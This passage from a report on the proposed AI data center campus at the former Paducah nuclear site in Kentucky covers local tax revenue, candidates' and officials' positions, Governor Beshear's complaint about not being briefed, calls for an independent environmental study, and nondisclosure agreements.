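Payroll tax would bring in more during construction. If 8,000 builders each earned $80,000 a year, a 1% tax would raise $6.4 million a year, but only while all of them were working.

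The partners also promise charitable contributions to local organizations. They have given no amounts and have not announced a binding agreement with the county or city on payments, local hiring or anything else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) analyzes ten such agreements between local governments and data center developers to help other communities negotiate. McCracken County has less leverage than most, since DOE owns the land and chose the companies. Its best chance to bargain would come if Brookfield asked for industrial revenue bonds.

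### The project's supporters

The two leading candidates for judge-executive in November 2026 both supported the campus. Craig Clymer, a Republican seeking a third term, replied "I'm fully supportive of AI" to a petition to keep data centers out of Kentucky (*Craig Clymer*, Change.org). Paducah's mayor, George Bray, who ran as an independent, called the campus a "generational opportunity" and promised to be open with the public about it. Danielle Guminski, a nurse practitioner, entered the race over the summer as a write-in candidate (Operle, 2026, *2026 McCracken County Judge-Executive general election*).

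Clymer beat Bray by 12,677 votes to 7,558, according to West Kentucky Star's *Clymer re-elected as McCracken Judge-executive over Bray*. All three county commissioners ran unopposed. The result keeps a supporter of the campus in charge of the county, but it is weak evidence of what voters think of the project because Bray supported it too. Elsewhere in Kentucky, candidates opposed to data center expansion won at least eight judge-executive races in which data centers were an issue, according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Data centers leave imprint on Kentucky elections*, a commentary published before the November vote.

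Members of Congress disagree about whether federal land should be used for data centers. The Republican Andy Barr, who lobbied for the Paducah project although his district is in central Kentucky, called it "historic" in NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*. Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, has introduced legislation to ban AI data centers on all federal land because of pollution and energy costs. Robert Stivers, the Republican president of the Kentucky Senate, called some questions about bills, water and noise "legitimate" but argued that Kentucky can protect communities and still welcome data centers (Niemeyer 2026, *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah's former nuclear plant*).

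Unions have so far given their clearest support to the enrichment projects. Two representatives of the steelworkers' union, which has members at the site, spoke in favor of the projects at a public meeting in June 2026. Construction unions would have an interest in the campus, but the partners have not announced a labor agreement with them.

### Beshear's complaint

Two days after the announcement, James (2026) reported in *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project* that Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, said he had not been kept informed. Two weeks later, he was still complaining that the Trump administration had not told him the scope of the plan beforehand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Beshear says Trump did not brief him before Kentucky data center plan* (2026).

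He objects to how DOE handled the announcement but has not called on the department to cancel the project. In June, according to WNKY's *Gov. Beshear*, he said he understood why people hesitated over any massive project and that Kentucky would not approve data centers that shifted energy costs onto residents.

The lack of consultation could cause practical problems. DOE can choose a tenant for federal land without the governor, but state agencies will decide on the power agreement, the sales tax exemption, and the air and water permits. Talks before the partners announced their dates might have shown which of these would be difficult.

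### The call for an independent study

Protect McCracken County, a group that includes some of the site's neighbors, began by opposing the two enrichment projects. Co-founder Erica Moore told Niemeyer that the group does not oppose development in general. It wants an independent environmental assessment of the enrichment projects and the data center together, mainly because they would all be on or near a Superfund site. It also points out that five million people downstream get their drinking water from the Ohio River. In May 2026, before DOE had named Brookfield, Moore suggested to county officials that the enrichment companies and any AI company that came to the site should share the cost of the assessment.

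Bray doubted that such a study was "really in the cards." DOE controls the site, he said, and it was unclear who would pay for the study or choose the firm to do it. He thought local regulation and oversight could still protect residents, but he acknowledged that local government had little control: "There's a train going downhill with General Matter and this data center."

Moore's proposal already answers his question about money, at least in principle. The county and the group could have a university or another outside body choose the firm. DOE's control of the site is the harder obstacle, because nobody can drill or take samples there without its permission. Even so, an independent team could learn a lot from DOE's published monitoring data and from samples taken outside the boundary.

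The group is right that none of DOE's reviews so far has covered all the projects together. Each project's effect on traffic, groundwater or air can be small, but separate reviews can miss a larger combined effect when the projects overlap. A combined DOE review would still not satisfy people who object to DOE or the companies studying their own plans.

### Secrecy

About 200 people came to a meeting on nuclear energy in Paducah on June 11, 2026 (Munson, 2026, *Around 200 turned out for the first of two public meetings*). Many of the speakers objected to nondisclosure agreements the city and county had signed with General Matter and GLE. Others raised the risk of further contamination, earthquakes and cancer, or asked for a study of the two projects' combined effects. State Senator Danny Carroll, who helped write the law that led to the meeting, said the health concerns were real but that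 safety and technology had improved since the old plant's time.

Those agreements concern the enrichment projects, and no similar one is known for the campus. Companies ask for them to protect trade secrets and keep rivals from learning their plans, and a town that refuses may lose a project to one that accepts. But officials may then commit to a project before residents know enough to question it. Bray and Clymer each led one of the governments that signed, so voters who disliked the agreements could not expect much change from either man.

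DOE's Request for Offer gave residents about eight months' notice that a data center might come. They did not learn the names of the companies, the size of the campus or the plan for a gas-fired power station until DOE had made its choice.

### Since the announcement

The argument over data centers has grown across Kentucky since August. In September, Woodford County, in the state's horse-breeding region, became the first in Kentucky to ban them permanently, citing the need to preserve farmland (Niemeyer, 2026, *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center*). On October 1, residents from around the state urged lawmakers to act soon (Goodman, 2026, *‘Kentuckians are watching:’ Lawmakers hear pleas to act on data centers*).

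McCracken County would find it much harder to impose a ban like Woodford's on the campus, because local zoning has limited force on federal land. The county would have more say over the power station and batteries if NextEra built them on private land.

The partners have promised residents several chances to comment, including public meetings. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of such a meeting in McCracken County, or of a county or city vote on bonds, payments or land for the project.
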